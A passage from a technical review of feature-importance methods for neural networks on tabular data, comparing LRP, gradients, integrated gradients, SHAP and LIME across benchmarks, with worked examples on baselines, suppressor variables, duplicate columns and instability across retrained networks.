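| DeepSHAP | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Gradient times input | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| LIME | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

(LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs for altered copies of a row.)

DeepSHAP did better than gradient times input even though the true scores were defined in a way that favours the latter. For the nonlinear and interaction tasks, Katakam defines the true score as the true slope times the input, so the main problem with gradient times input here seems to have been errors in the network's slopes. The networks had fitted their noisy training labels perfectly, which is likely to make slopes erratic. Integrated gradients did no better than gradient times input on these two tasks. It did do better in Koenen and Wright's tests,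 but those used the contribution itself as the reference.

The low correlations overstate how badly the methods rank the variables. In the linear task, 15 variables have a true score of zero, so they share a rank. A method that orders the five informative variables perfectly but gives the other 15 small unequal scores can reach a correlation of only 0.76. The maximum is lower in the other tasks, where only two to four variables enter each class's score. A network can also add the same amount to all three logits without changing its predictions, so the "true" attributions of a single logit may not be quite right for that network.

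Katakam's benchmark does not include plain gradients, but the winning method, AGOP-IxG, is built on them. It multiplies the gradient in each row by a matrix computed from the gradients of all training rows, which suppresses directions in which the output rarely changes. In the linear task, AGOP-IxG assigned 7% of the total score to irrelevant variables, while gradient times input assigned them 30%. This fits the earlier finding that gradients are good at separating relevant from irrelevant variables, but the evidence is indirect and comes from the method's developer.

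### RENTT: an exact answer to one question

Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, take a different approach with a method called RENTT. Instead of simulating data with a known answer, they derive importance scores from the network itself. They turn a ReLU network into an equivalent decision tree:

1. Each level of the tree checks whether one hidden neuron is on or off.
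2. Each path through the tree therefore corresponds to one pattern of active neurons.
3. The end of the path holds the linear formula that the network applies to all rows with that pattern.
4. The formula's coefficients are the "effects", and each coefficient times the input's value is a "contribution".

The example network has two hidden neurons and up to four paths. Row A takes the path where both neurons are on and the formula is 3·x1 + 2·x2 − x3. The effects for row A are therefore the gradient, and the contributions are the basic LRP scores.

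Ordinary gradient software gives the same local scores as RENTT without building a tree, which could take 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory for a network with 10,000 hidden neurons. RENTT is exact about the network's local formula, but Monke and colleagues also use its scores as the ground truth for judging other methods. Any method that measures contributions from a different baseline must then appear wrong. They acknowledge that such a comparison may favour one interpretation of importance.

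Their two known functions contain no interactions. One is the absolute value of x, for which RENTT recovered the slopes −1 and 1. SHAP's scores differed from RENTT's contributions by a constant 0.5, because SHAP measures from the average prediction. The other is:

y = 4·x1 + x2 + 0.001·x3

RENTT found the expected effect of 4 for x1. Monke and colleagues compared its global contributions with two global methods based on Shapley values. Shapley effects divide the variance of the output among the variables, and SAGE divides the model's predictive power. All three methods ranked the variables correctly. Their values differed widely, as expected for quantities in different units.

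On real tabular datasets, where the correct ranking is unknown, agreement between RENTT's ranking and Shapley effects ranged from 0.98 for diabetes classification to −0.41 for forest types, with 0.005 for car evaluations (1 is perfect agreement). Monke and colleagues conclude that the existing methods diverge from the ground truth. They scaled every input to between 0 and 1, so RENTT measures each contribution from the lowest value in the column. This baseline could explain part of the disagreement.

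RENTT's averaging could explain another part. It averages the absolute contributions within each activation pattern, then gives every pattern the same weight. If 990 rows share one pattern and 10 rows share another, the 10 rows get half the weight in the global score. Its global effects are averages of signed slopes, so they would be zero for the absolute value of x.

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) also defines true importance by the trained model's behaviour. Its tabular test has three inputs, each with 101 possible values from 0 to 1, and the class depends on a weighted sum of their sines, without interactions. An input's true importance in a row is the drop in the model's output when that input is lowered by one step of 0.01. The altered row is always a possible case, and the definition needs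 no baseline. But because the step is so small, this drop is almost exactly the slope times 0.01. In Row A of the example network, the true scores would be 0.03, 0.02 and −0.01, so the gradient's order would count as correct and the order from basic LRP as wrong.

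## How far do the rankings agree on real tables?

In simulated data, the correct ranking follows from the formula that produced the data, but nobody has such a formula for a real table. Researchers therefore measure how far the methods agree with each other, or compare them with a substitute standard, such as another model's ranking or how much performance drops when columns are removed.

Many of these comparisons leave out LRP, including the study in which Krishna and colleagues named the disagreement problem. Harris and Grzes tested LRP against sensitivity analysis on five real tables in *Comparing Explanations between Random Forests and Artificial Neural Networks*, and Ullah and colleagues tested it on two tables.

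### Six methods on two tables

Krishna and colleagues used the COMPAS data, with seven variables on 4,937 criminal defendants, and the German Credit data, with 20 variables on 1,000 loan applicants. The COMPAS network predicted whether a commercial algorithm had rated a defendant as high risk, and the German Credit network predicted credit risk. Both networks had four hidden ReLU layers.

The six methods were the gradient, SmoothGrad, gradient times input, integrated gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from the model's outputs. Gradient times input can stand in for basic LRP here because the two are equal in a ReLU network.

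For each pair of methods, the researchers averaged six measures of agreement over the test rows. The table shows these measures for the slopes and basic LRP scores of Row A, using the top two variables. The last column gives each measure's average for two random orders of seven variables with random signs, using the top five, as in the COMPAS test.

| Measure | What it counts | Row A | Random orders |
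|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top k that both lists contain | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Rank agreement | The same, but only in the same position | 0 | 0.14 |
| Sign agreement | The same as the first, but only with the same sign | 0.5 | 0.36 |
| Signed rank agreement | Same position and same sign | 0 | 0.07 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's ρ over all variables | −0.5 | 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of all pairs in the same order | 0.33 | 0.5 |

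On COMPAS, feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement tended to be slightly higher than the other measures. Random rankings would also produce this pattern. Any two top-five lists drawn from seven variables have at least three variables in common, so feature agreement cannot fall below 0.6.

The gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. Koenen and Wright's grouping predicts this split between slopes and contributions. The split also appeared in logistic regression, where the logit is a linear function of the inputs. There, the slope is the coefficient b and gradient times input is b·x, and both are exact, so the disagreement cannot come from an error in either method.

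The rank correlation on COMPAS was negative in multiple rows for 10 of the 15 pairs of methods. Agreement was even lower on German Credit, and Krishna and colleagues attribute this partly to its larger number of variables. Chance alone would make rank agreement lower on German Credit, since a variable has the same position in two random orders one time in 20 there and one time in seven on COMPAS.

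The methods disagreed about as much on the networks as on logistic regression, or more. The researchers suggest that a complex model makes it harder for any method to find the true explanation. But curvature and interactions also make methods that agree on a linear model disagree, without making any of them wrong.

They then asked 25 people, mostly users of such methods, how far pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network agreed. Each pair explained the row on which the two methods' rankings agreed best, yet 68% of the answers were "mostly disagree" or "completely disagree". When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the cases where it was one of the two methods, and gradient times input in 7.0%. They commonly cited a method's theory or recency, a match with their intuition, or a belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. One participant gave a better answer,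 that the choice depends on whether one wants a comparison with a baseline or the model's immediate local behaviour.

### When a disagreement is informative

In their July 2026 taxonomy, Sarpong and Commey turn that answer into a principle. A disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share four choices: how to represent a missing input, the baseline, the path from the baseline to the row, and how to generate altered copies of the row. Otherwise the disagreement reflects the choices. In their view, it would be strange if plain gradients and KernelSHAP agreed, because they compute different quantities. (They also cite a median rank correlation below 0.5 from the disagreement study, a figure that Krishna and colleagues do not state in their text.)

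They propose four steps for investigating a disagreement:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output and score the same units. One method may explain a logit and the other a probability, or one may score single one-hot columns and the other whole variables.
2. Compare the baselines and the treatment of missing inputs. One method may fill in values from other rows, while another averages the output over rows that share the known values. The two differ when inputs are correlated.
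3. Estimate each method's approximation error by running it again with more samples or steps.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the first three steps match.

The disagreement study did well on the third step. It increased the number of samples until the scores stopped changing, and on COMPAS it used all 128 combinations of inputs to compute exact Shapley values. The gradient and gradient times input fail the second step because a gradient has no baseline.

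The principle is a little too strong, though, because a disagreement between two methods that differ in one known choice can reveal something about the model. Gradient times input and integrated gradients from zero give the same scores for a linear function without a threshold, so a gap between them points to curvature, a threshold or an interaction. Two methods that share every choice may compute the same number, in which case any gap between their results comes from sampling error and not from the model.

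### Sensitivity against LRP in shallow networks

Harris and Grzes used networks with one hidden ReLU layer and no biases, and scaled every input to between 0 and 1. Their sensitivity score for an input was the square root of the sum of the squared slopes of all class outputs, so it was never negative. Their version of LRP passed relevance only through connections with positive weights. They picked 100 rows from each table, trained a network for each picked row on all the other rows, and averaged the ranks.

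LRP's rankings disagreed with those of the other methods on most of the real tables. For diabetic eye disease, LRP missed two of the three variables that every other method ranked highest, while sensitivity analysis agreed well with most of the others. LRP correlated strongly with the rest only on a table of phishing websites.

Four of the six scores came from random forests, so "the rest" were mainly forests. All four were variants of one method, which counts how often the trees split on a variable along the row's path. This is a weak standard because the four scores are not independent and a forest may rely on different variables from the network. On the white wine data, the forest with standard trees was 71% accurate and the network 59%, so they had clearly learned different things.

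LRP also did poorly on simulated data, which gave a sounder standard for judging the rankings. When a single variable decided the class, sensitivity analysis nearly always ranked it first, but LRP did not do so reliably. In a task where the weights on ten variables increased steadily, the LRP scores clearly showed the correct order only with 250,000 rows and 24 hidden neurons.

Harris and Grzes suspect that LRP suits deep networks and low-level inputs such as pixels. The rule they chose may explain more. Consider this function, which equals x1 for inputs between 0 and 1:

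f = ReLU(x1 + 4·x2) − ReLU(4·x2)

| Score at x1 = x2 = 0.5 | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 1 | 0 |
| Basic LRP | 0.5 | 0 |
| LRP through positive weights only | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The second neuron has a negative weight on the output, so the positive-weights rule assigns all the relevance to the first neuron. x2 supplies 2 of that neuron's total of 2.5, so it gets 80% of the relevance even though it doesn't affect the output.

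Scaling the inputs to between 0 and 1 causes another problem, because LRP passes little relevance to an input near zero. In the single-variable task, a row is in class 1 when x1 is below 0.5. The experiment is therefore evidence against this rule on inputs between 0 and 1, but we can conclude much less from it about the basic rule on standardised inputs.

Ullah and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion when they applied LRP, LIME and SHAP to a convolutional network for credit card fraud and telecom customer churn. They reported that LRP was more effective than the other two, both for single rows and over the whole test set. LRP took 1–2 seconds, compared with 22 for LIME and 108 for SHAP. This speed advantage is easy to believe, because LRP needs one forward and one backward pass, while LIME and SHAP usually need outputs for many altered inputs.

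The claim about effectiveness is harder to accept as a general result. The validation of LRP highlighted variables that could improve the model, which shows that those variables carry information but not that the original network relied on them in that order. A convolutional network also combines neighbouring columns, so its predictions can depend on column order, which is arbitrary in most tables.

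### A sensitivity score that was almost always negative

In *PLAY*, Dietl, Kasneci and colleagues (2020) compared three methods on the German Credit data, none of them LRP. LICON computes the gradient by multiplying weights and activation slopes layer by layer. GSA, a sampling-based sensitivity method, moves one input through six evenly spaced values while holding the others fixed, and records the outputs. PLAY, their own method, computes the LICON score at each of those points and averages the results.

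GSA made almost all influences negative, and the researchers had no reasonable explanation. The algorithm in Dietl (2018), in *Methods for Understanding the Influence of Input Variables on the Decision*, the master's thesis behind the paper, suggests one. It averages absolute changes:

influence = (sum of |output at a point − output at the previous point|) / number of steps

A probability that rises from 0.2 to 0.5 to 0.8 scores 0.3, and so does one that falls from 0.8 to 0.5 to 0.2. The two class probabilities add up to 1, so they always change by the same amount and both classes get the same score. Dietl then counted the non-target class's score as a negative influence on the target class. This convention set the sign regardless of the direction of the effect, so the sign is meaningless, but the sizes could still rank the variables.

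The standard for German Credit was a set of regression coefficients, which the thesis treats as "truth". A network that has learned a nonlinear effect should differ from a regression, and correlated inputs can reverse a coefficient's sign, as in the wage model. Dietl and colleagues accepted some of LICON's departures from the coefficients as reasonable, for example because payment plans at other banks might show that those banks trust the customer.

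Their artificial data provided a better standard for judging the ranking, with five inputs whose intended correlations with the outcome were 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0. PLAY gave them scores of 0.908, 0.903, 0.685, 0.479 and −1. The researchers call this the correct order, which is true if the signs count, but ranking by absolute value puts the irrelevant input first.

They also trained a logistic regression to predict the class from the influence scores, and PLAY's scores predicted it better than LICON's. This shows that the scores contain information about the class, but not that they are explanations, because the original inputs contain such information too.

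### Removal tests and the value that fills the gap

Removal tests evaluate a ranking without using another model as a standard. The analyst replaces the top-ranked inputs with a neutral value and measures how much the output or the accuracy changes. If the ranking is good, this should degrade the result more than replacing the same number of randomly chosen inputs. The reverse test keeps only the top-ranked inputs and checks whether the network still makes the same prediction.

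The neutral value a test fills in can decide which method scores best. In a linear model, setting an input to zero changes the prediction by exactly b·x, its gradient times input score. Setting it to the column's average changes the prediction by b·(x − mean), its integrated gradients score with the average as baseline. For the first person in the wage table, these two scores rank the variables in exactly opposite orders, so gradient times input would be perfect and the average-baseline scores completely reversed if the test filled in zeros, and the results would switch if it filled in averages. In a nonlinear network the match is only approximate, but a method whose baseline equals the replacement value still has an advantage.

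Sarpong and Commey restate a more general result by Yeh and colleagues about infidelity, the average squared difference between the change in output that the scores predict and the actual change. For any fixed way of altering the inputs, a formula gives the scores with the lowest infidelity, so the choice of alterations determines which scores are best by this measure.

Replacing an input with zeros can also create rows unlike any in the training data, so accuracy may drop sharply because the network extrapolates poorly rather than because the input is important.

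ROAR ("remove and retrain") deals with this by training a new network after the removal. If the same columns are constant in every row, the new network can learn nothing from them and its biases can absorb the chosen constant, so the replacement value hardly matters. But ROAR measures the information in the removed columns that the remaining columns cannot replace, so its result describes the data more than the original network.

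According to Sarpong and Commey, Tomsett and colleagues found that the method ranked highest by one faithfulness measure is often ranked lowest by another.

### The AGOP-IxG benchmark on real data

Katakam used ROAR to test AGOP-IxG, the method that had the best rank correlations in his simulated tables. It filters each row's gradient before multiplying it by the input:

1. Compute the gradient of the predicted class's logit for every training row.
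2. For every pair of inputs, multiply their two slopes within each row and average the products over the rows. The averages form a square matrix.
3. Find the matrix's main directions (its eigenvectors) and keep those whose strength (eigenvalue) is above 1% of the strongest.
4. Multiply a new row's gradient by the reduced matrix, then multiply each result by the input's distance from its training average.
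5. Take absolute values and scale them to add up to 1.

Suppose the slope of x1 is 3 or −3 and the slope of x2 is 0.2 or −0.2, with independent and equally likely signs. The two strengths are 9 and 0.04, and since the second is less than 1% of the first, x2 gets a score of zero. If the slope of x2 were 1 or −1 instead, the filter would keep both directions but turn slopes of 3 and 1 into 27 and 1. Because the filter removes weak directions and can greatly exaggerate the gaps between the others, its percentages are not shares of the output.

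In all three simulated tasks, AGOP-IxG gave the least credit to irrelevant variables. If all variables had equal scores, the irrelevant ones would receive 75% of the credit in the first two tasks and 70% in the third.

| Method | Linear | Nonlinear | Interaction | Seconds per test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 7% | 24% | 40% | 0.02–0.10 |
| DeepSHAP | 16% | 41% | 50% | 33 |
| Integrated gradients | 25% | 45% | 53% | 2 |
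| Gradient times input | 30% | 46% | 54% | 0.01 |
| LIME | 17% | 62% | 63% | 15 |

The methods scored closer together on top-k precision, the share of the true top variables that a method places in its own top k. LIME led the linear task with 0.915 to AGOP-IxG's 0.895, DeepSHAP led the nonlinear task with 0.515 to AGOP-IxG's 0.514, and AGOP-IxG led the interaction task with 0.521 to DeepSHAP's 0.478. As with the rank correlations, values near 0.5 are better than they look. In the last two tasks, zero-scored variables fill part of the "true" top five or six, so even an excellent method could reach only about 0.5–0.7.

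The real tables were Adult, used to predict whether a person has a high income from 104 columns, and Credit, used to predict default on a credit card from 23. Katakam averaged each method's scores over the training rows to rank the columns, replaced the top 5, 10, 20, 30 or 50% of columns with their means from the training data, and retrained the network. The result is the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of columns replaced, averaged over four repetitions. A lower area means that accuracy fell faster, so the ranking was better.

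| Method | Adult | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.3940 | 0.3813 |
| Gradient times input | 0.3942 | 0.3834 |
| LIME | 0.3951 | 0.3743 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.3974 | 0.3755 |
| AGOP-IxG | 0.4005 | 0.3787 |

The best and worst methods differed by 0.0065 on Adult and 0.0091 on Credit. Katakam calls the Adult gap a relative difference of about 1.7% and concludes that all five methods identify comparably important variables.

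That comparison makes the differences look smaller than they are. The curve covers removals from 0 to 50%, so dividing the area under it by 0.5 gives the average accuracy. On Adult, the network's accuracy is 81.5% with all the columns, and it averages 78.8% for integrated gradients and 80.1% for AGOP-IxG, which are losses of 2.7 and 1.4 percentage points. On Credit, the average losses range from 0.7 points for gradient times input to 2.5 for LIME.

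But no method won consistently. Gradient times input was second on Adult and last on Credit. The test itself is also weak in several ways:

- It includes no random ranking, so we can't tell whether any of the methods beat chance.
- About 78% of the customers in the Credit data did not default. Always predicting "no default" would therefore be about as accurate as the full network, at 77.4%, which leaves accuracy little room to reveal a good ranking.
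- Adult contains one-hot columns. If a variable has two categories and the test removes one of its columns, the other still carries the same information.

On Adult, removing the 5–10% of columns ranked highest even raised accuracy to about 82% for every method except LIME. Katakam suggests that the new network switched to correlated columns. Another possibility is that it overfitted less with fewer columns.

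The benchmark doesn't include plain gradients or LRP by name, although gradient times input again covers basic LRP. It gives no good reason to prefer one method for a global ranking. It also doesn't show that the rankings were alike, because removing different columns can cause the same loss of accuracy.

### Columns spread over several tables

Many organisations keep their data in several linked tables, for example one for drivers and one for races. Levi-Yosefi, Agmon and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning*, ranked the columns of four such databases, each with 21 to 140 columns. For each database, they trained two kinds of network, a transformer and one that passes messages between linked rows, on one regression task and one classification task.

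The study includes neither LRP nor any gradient-based method. Its authors consider gradients poorly suited to tables that mix numbers with categories, dates and text. They compared four other methods:

- **Single-column ablation** replaces one column with a fixed value and averages the absolute change in the prediction. This is a sensitivity score with a large step.
- **Monte Carlo Shapley and Kernel SHAP** are two ways of estimating Shapley values for the same kind of change.
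- **Mask learning** searches for a small set of columns that is enough to preserve the predictions.

The similarity score runs from 0, when two top-k lists have no column in common, to 1, when the lists match. It treats columns with nearly equal scores as tied. Most methods agreed closely in the regression tasks and much less in the classification tasks. The type of task affected agreement more than the kind of network did.

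The finding comes from four regression tasks and four classification tasks, and the two tasks in each database predict different things. In one database, the regression predicts a Formula 1 driver's average finishing position, while the classification predicts whether the driver will fail to finish a race. The regression may have had a more obvious top column, since all the methods gave past finishing positions the highest score in one of the networks. A cleaner test would predict the same outcome once as a number and once as a yes/no class.

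Single-column ablation often gave nearly the same ranking as the Shapley estimates. Its median run was 9.3 times faster than Kernel SHAP, which was 37 times faster than Monte Carlo sampling. Levi-Yosefi and colleagues conclude that ablation can often replace the Shapley methods. The rankings agree partly because all three methods fill in the same values, namely the average for numbers, dates and text, and the most frequent category for categorical columns. Ablation would still miss columns that can replace each other, which Shapley values detect.

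Mask learning often ranked the columns differently from the other three methods. It looks for a sufficient set of columns instead of scoring each one separately, and it fills in random values from the column. By Sarpong and Commey's standard, this difference is weak evidence about the networks.

The researchers also ran removal tests without retraining, measuring how far the predictions moved when they removed the top columns or kept only those. Methods with similar rankings usually got similar results, but so did some methods whose rankings differed more. In one clinical trial task, Kernel SHAP and mask learning had a similarity of only 0.68 for the top 20% of columns, yet their removal results were almost the same. The tests replaced removed columns with the same fixed values that ablation and the Shapley methods use, which put mask learning at a disadvantage.

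## Does the ranking describe the data or only this network?

A network can rely heavily on a column that, taken alone, has nothing to do with the outcome. Such a column is a suppressor variable. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, give a simple case:

x1 = signal + noise

x2 = noise

outcome = signal

Nobody could predict the outcome from x2 alone. But subtracting x2 removes the noise from x1, so the best model is f = x1 − x2. In a row where the signal is 1 and the noise is 2, the output is 1 and the scores are:

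| | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 3 | 2 |
| Slope | 1 | −1 |
| Basic LRP score | 3 | −2 |
| Covariance with the outcome, if the signal's SD is 1 | 1 | 0 |

Both methods assign importance to x2, and its negative slope wrongly suggests that high values of x2 go with low outcomes. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) describe a medical example in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*. A blood marker reveals a disease, but its normal level differs between men and women, and the disease is equally common in both. A good model uses sex to adjust for the difference in normal levels. A doctor who sees sex ranked high could wrongly conclude that the disease is more common in one sex.

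A suppressor can even rank first. Suppose columns A and B each contain the signal, the same noise and a small error of their own, and column C contains only the noise. The best linear model averages A and B and subtracts C, so its weights are in the ratio 0.5, 0.5 and −1. If the signal and the noise have an SD of 1 and the errors have an SD of 0.5, the standardised slopes are in the ratio 0.75, 0.75 and −1, so the suppressor, C, has the largest slope in absolute value.

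### A test on data with suppressors

Wilming and colleagues tested the problem on simulated images of 8 by 8 pixels. The signal always occupied the upper left and lower left corners, so each pixel had a fixed meaning, like a column in a table. A distractor unrelated to the class occupied the upper left and upper right corners, and all pixels had correlated noise. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths, trained linear classifiers, including a single-layer network, and averaged the absolute scores over the validation images.

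They measured how often a randomly chosen signal pixel outranked a randomly chosen pixel without signal. Guessing gives 0.5. At the strongest signal, the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate, but LIME and permutation importance (the loss of accuracy after shuffling one input) reached only about 0.6. LRP and SHAP did moderately well. LRP assigned more relevance to the upper right corner, which held only the distractor, than to the lower left corner, which held only the signal.

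The best methods came close to 1, and they use the covariance between each input and the output instead of the weights alone. In the two-column example, this covariance is zero for x2. When the researchers scored images one by one, the plain gradient ranked just behind the two covariance-based methods for networks and ahead of LRP. LRP probably did worse than the gradient because basic LRP multiplies each weight by the pixel's value, and the distractor was more than five times as strong as the signal.

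### Does x2 matter?

One reply is that x2 does affect the model's prediction. If the instrument that records x2 fails and reports 0, the prediction in the row above rises from 1 to 3. An engineer would want to know that, and Wilming and colleagues accept that a column's influence on the output can be useful for debugging. They object to interpreting that influence as a relationship between the column and the outcome.

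The scores measure whether this network's output depends on x2, while Wilming and colleagues ask whether x2 is associated with the outcome. Even without that association, x2 adds information about the outcome once x1 is known, and this is also a fact about the data. Removal tests therefore tend to agree with the scores. Setting x2 to zero raises the mean squared error from zero to the variance of the noise, and a new model trained without x2 would also be less accurate.

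Wilming and colleagues propose that an input should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome. This rule works for their linear data, but in the XOR task it would exclude both relevant inputs, which predict the class only in combination. They acknowledge that in nonlinear problems the information may lie only in how the inputs depend on each other.

### Two identical columns

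Suppose a table contains the same measurement twice, as x1 and x2, and an unrelated column x3. All three are standardised. These four models make identical predictions for every row in the table:

| Model | Slopes | Relevance when every input is 2 | Order by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + 0.8·x3 | 1, 0, 0.8 | 2, 0, 1.6 | x1, x3, x2 |
| 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 0.8·x3 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 | 1, 1, 1.6 | x3, then a tie |
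| x2 + 0.8·x3 | 0, 1, 0.8 | 0, 2, 1.6 | x2, x3, x1 |
| 3·x1 − 2·x2 + 0.8·x3 | 3, −2, 0.8 | 6, −4, 1.6 | x1, x2, x3 |

The data cannot show which model is right, and which one a network learns depends on chance. Because x1 and x2 are always equal, their weights to a given hidden neuron receive the same update at every training step. The difference between the weights therefore stays at its random starting value, unless a penalty on large weights shrinks it.

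The signed slopes of the two copies always add up to 1, and their signed relevance scores always add up to 2. The summed slope is the effect of moving both copies together, and the predictions on the data determine that effect. Ranking the pair as one variable is therefore safer.

Strongly correlated columns cause a milder version of the same problem. If x1 and x2 have a correlation of 0.95, the predictions of the first two models differ by 0.5·(x1 − x2), which has an SD of only 0.16. A small or noisy dataset may not reveal which model is better.

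*Feature Importance for Deep Neural Networks* (Fluri, 2024) fits these findings. It compared attribution methods on prediction tasks of varying complexity. The methods worked well when the inputs were almost uncorrelated and considerably worse as the correlation rose, while adding irrelevant inputs made little difference. An irrelevant input that is independent of the others cannot substitute for them, so training should tend to push its weight towards zero. Higgs and colleagues warn that a model can keep its skill after its variables are selected by LRP scores, even if those variables do not reflect the correct mechanism.

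*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that no ranking of such columns can be faithful to each model, stable under retraining and complete (without ties). If one accurate model relies more on x1 and another relies more on x2, any ranking without ties that stays the same for both must be wrong about one of them. Reporting a tie avoids this conflict. Caraker et al. also surveyed 77 public datasets and found that 68% had rankings that were unstable under retraining.

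### Fifty networks, one bus survey

De Oña and Garrido (2014), in *Extracting the contribution of independent variables in neural network models*, showed how large the instability can be. They used a survey of 858 bus passengers, who rated 12 aspects of the service and its overall quality. After comparing 30 network sizes, they chose six hidden neurons and trained 50 networks that differed only in their random starting weights.

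Most of the trained networks predicted overall quality with an average error below 5%. Yet the partial derivatives method could give any of the 12 variables a relative importance anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on the network. One-at-a-time profiles were steadier for some variables, and service frequency always scored above 70%.

Their remedy is to average each variable's importance over the 50 networks before ranking. These are some of the averages, in percent of the highest-ranked variable:

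| Variable | Profile | Perturbation | Connection weights | Partial derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Speed | 78 | 64 | 76 | 73 |
| Information | 64 | 43 | 67 | 71 |
| Proximity | 60 | 23 | 55 | 58 |
| Cleanliness | 3 | 7 | 27 | 44 |

All four methods now had the same top three variables, and the rank correlations between their full lists ranged from 0.90 to 0.98. The percentages still differed widely, for example for cleanliness, and de Oña and Garrido leave it to an expert to choose among them.

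Part of the instability may come from the derivative score, because its formula averages signed slopes, so positive and negative slopes can cancel. Training a second set of 50 networks would have directly tested whether the averaged ranking is repeatable, but this was not done.

### Accurate models of different types

Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared types of model instead of repeated runs of one type. For the main experiment, Thackshanaramana trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on 24 datasets, then compared their Shapley values on rows that all five put in the same class. The rank correlation averaged 0.68 between two tree-based models, but only 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression.

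XGBoost (a tree-based model) and the logistic regression predicted the same class for 200 people in the Adult income data, but at least one of their top three variables differed for 99.5% of these people. XGBoost relied on marital status, relationship and occupation, while the logistic regression relied on education, sex and age. A model can use some of these columns in place of others, since "husband" and "wife" in the relationship column also indicate marital status and sex.

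A smaller comparison included neural networks:

| Pair of models | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Two linear models | 0.83 |
| Two tree-based models | 0.72 |
| Two neural networks | 0.55 |
| Linear and tree-based | 0.53 |
| Neural network and either other type | 0.51 |

Two neural networks agreed only slightly more with each other than with a different type of model. Thackshanaramana attributes this to random starting weights and the order of training, and accepts that it complicates the claim that the type of model causes disagreement.

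Another experiment, meant to remove the randomness of training, compared two XGBoost models with different random seeds and found a correlation of 1.000 with no variation. This result is less convincing than it looks, because XGBoost does not sample rows or columns at random by default, so the two models were probably identical.

Thackshanaramana also presents a theorem about tree-based and linear models. It states that if the true relationship contains an interaction, tree-based models will agree more with each other than with linear models, however much data there is. Without interactions, the gap is supposed to vanish. Simple examples contradict both parts:

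- **An interaction without a gap:** Let the true logit be 10·x1 + x2 + 0.01·x1·x2, where each input is independently −1 or 1 with equal probability. The interaction changes each Shapley value by only 0.005, which is too little to alter the order in any row. A linear model close to 10·x1 + x2 therefore gives the same rankings.
- **A gap without an interaction:** Let the true function be x1² + x2, with x1 symmetric around zero and independent of x2. A tree can learn the square, but the best linear model gives x1 a weight of zero.

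The proof also uses "the same prediction" in two ways. The paper calls two models equivalent if they assign the same class to every row. The proof that tree-based models come to agree relies on Shapley values depending only on the prediction function. If that function returns the class, the same argument would show that an equivalent tree and linear model agree too. If it returns the logit, equivalent models can have different prediction functions. For example, the logits 3·x1 + x2 and x1 + 3·x2 are both positive when both inputs are 1, but they rank the inputs in opposite orders.

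The measured disagreement does not depend on the theorem. But the study compared models that chose the same class, not necessarily with the same output, and their accuracy was similar but not equal (79% for the logistic regression and about 82–83% for the tree-based models). It also used different Shapley estimators for the tree-based models and the logistic regression, which could account for part of the disagreement.

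### Small changes to a row

A single network's ranking can also change when a row changes slightly. Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, measured this for DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and LRP with the gamma rule on eight tables. They made about 100 altered copies of each row by moving its numbers slightly towards those of a similar row and occasionally copying a category from that row. They kept only the copies with the same predicted class as the original and averaged the rank correlations between the original's scores and each copy's.

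A row counted as robust if this average was at least 0.8 and similar rows also tended to reach 0.8. Vascotto and colleagues combined the three methods in two ways, by a weighted average of ranks and by a plain average of scores:

| Table | Robust rows, ranks | Robust rows, scores |
|---|---|---|
| Ocean | 79% | 54% |
| Bank marketing | 65% | 45% |
| Adult | 63% | 73% |
| White wine | 8% | 57% |
| Mushroom | 0% | 0% |

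The mushroom network was 100% accurate, so accuracy does not guarantee robust scores. But all the mushroom columns are categorical, and replacing a category is not a small change. The wine result depends so much on how the methods are combined that we can learn little about the network alone from either figure.

A ranking can change without being wrong. Two variables with nearly equal scores can swap places after a tiny change, and the slopes of a curved function should differ between rows. Still, predictions for the non-robust rows were often less certain. On a table of credit applications, three networks of different sizes disagreed about the class of 44% of the non-robust rows and 18% of the others. There was no such difference on a table of beans.

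The study does not establish whether sensitivity or relevance scores are more robust. Vascotto and colleagues excluded plain gradients and gradient times input because earlier work had found them unstable. They also removed highly correlated columns before training, so results might be worse on an ordinary table that still contains them.

### What averaging over networks can repair

Averaging reduces the part of a score that comes from random starting weights. With 50 independently started networks, the random variation in the average is about one seventh of that in a single network. Caraker and colleagues give a formula for the number of models needed to order two variables, where σ is the SD of the difference between their scores across models and Δ is its average size:

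number of models = 2.71·σ² / Δ²

If the average difference is half its SD and the differences are normally distributed, 11 models are enough to reduce the chance of the wrong order to roughly 5%. For two identical columns the average difference is zero, so no number of models can order them.

Averaging the signed scores over networks within each row before taking absolute values avoids counting cancelling weights as importance. Suppose x1 and x2 are copies of each other, and one network computes 3·x1 − 2·x2 + 0.8·x3 while another computes −2·x1 + 3·x2 + 0.8·x3. The average signed slopes are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, but the average absolute slopes are 2.5, 2.5 and 0.8.

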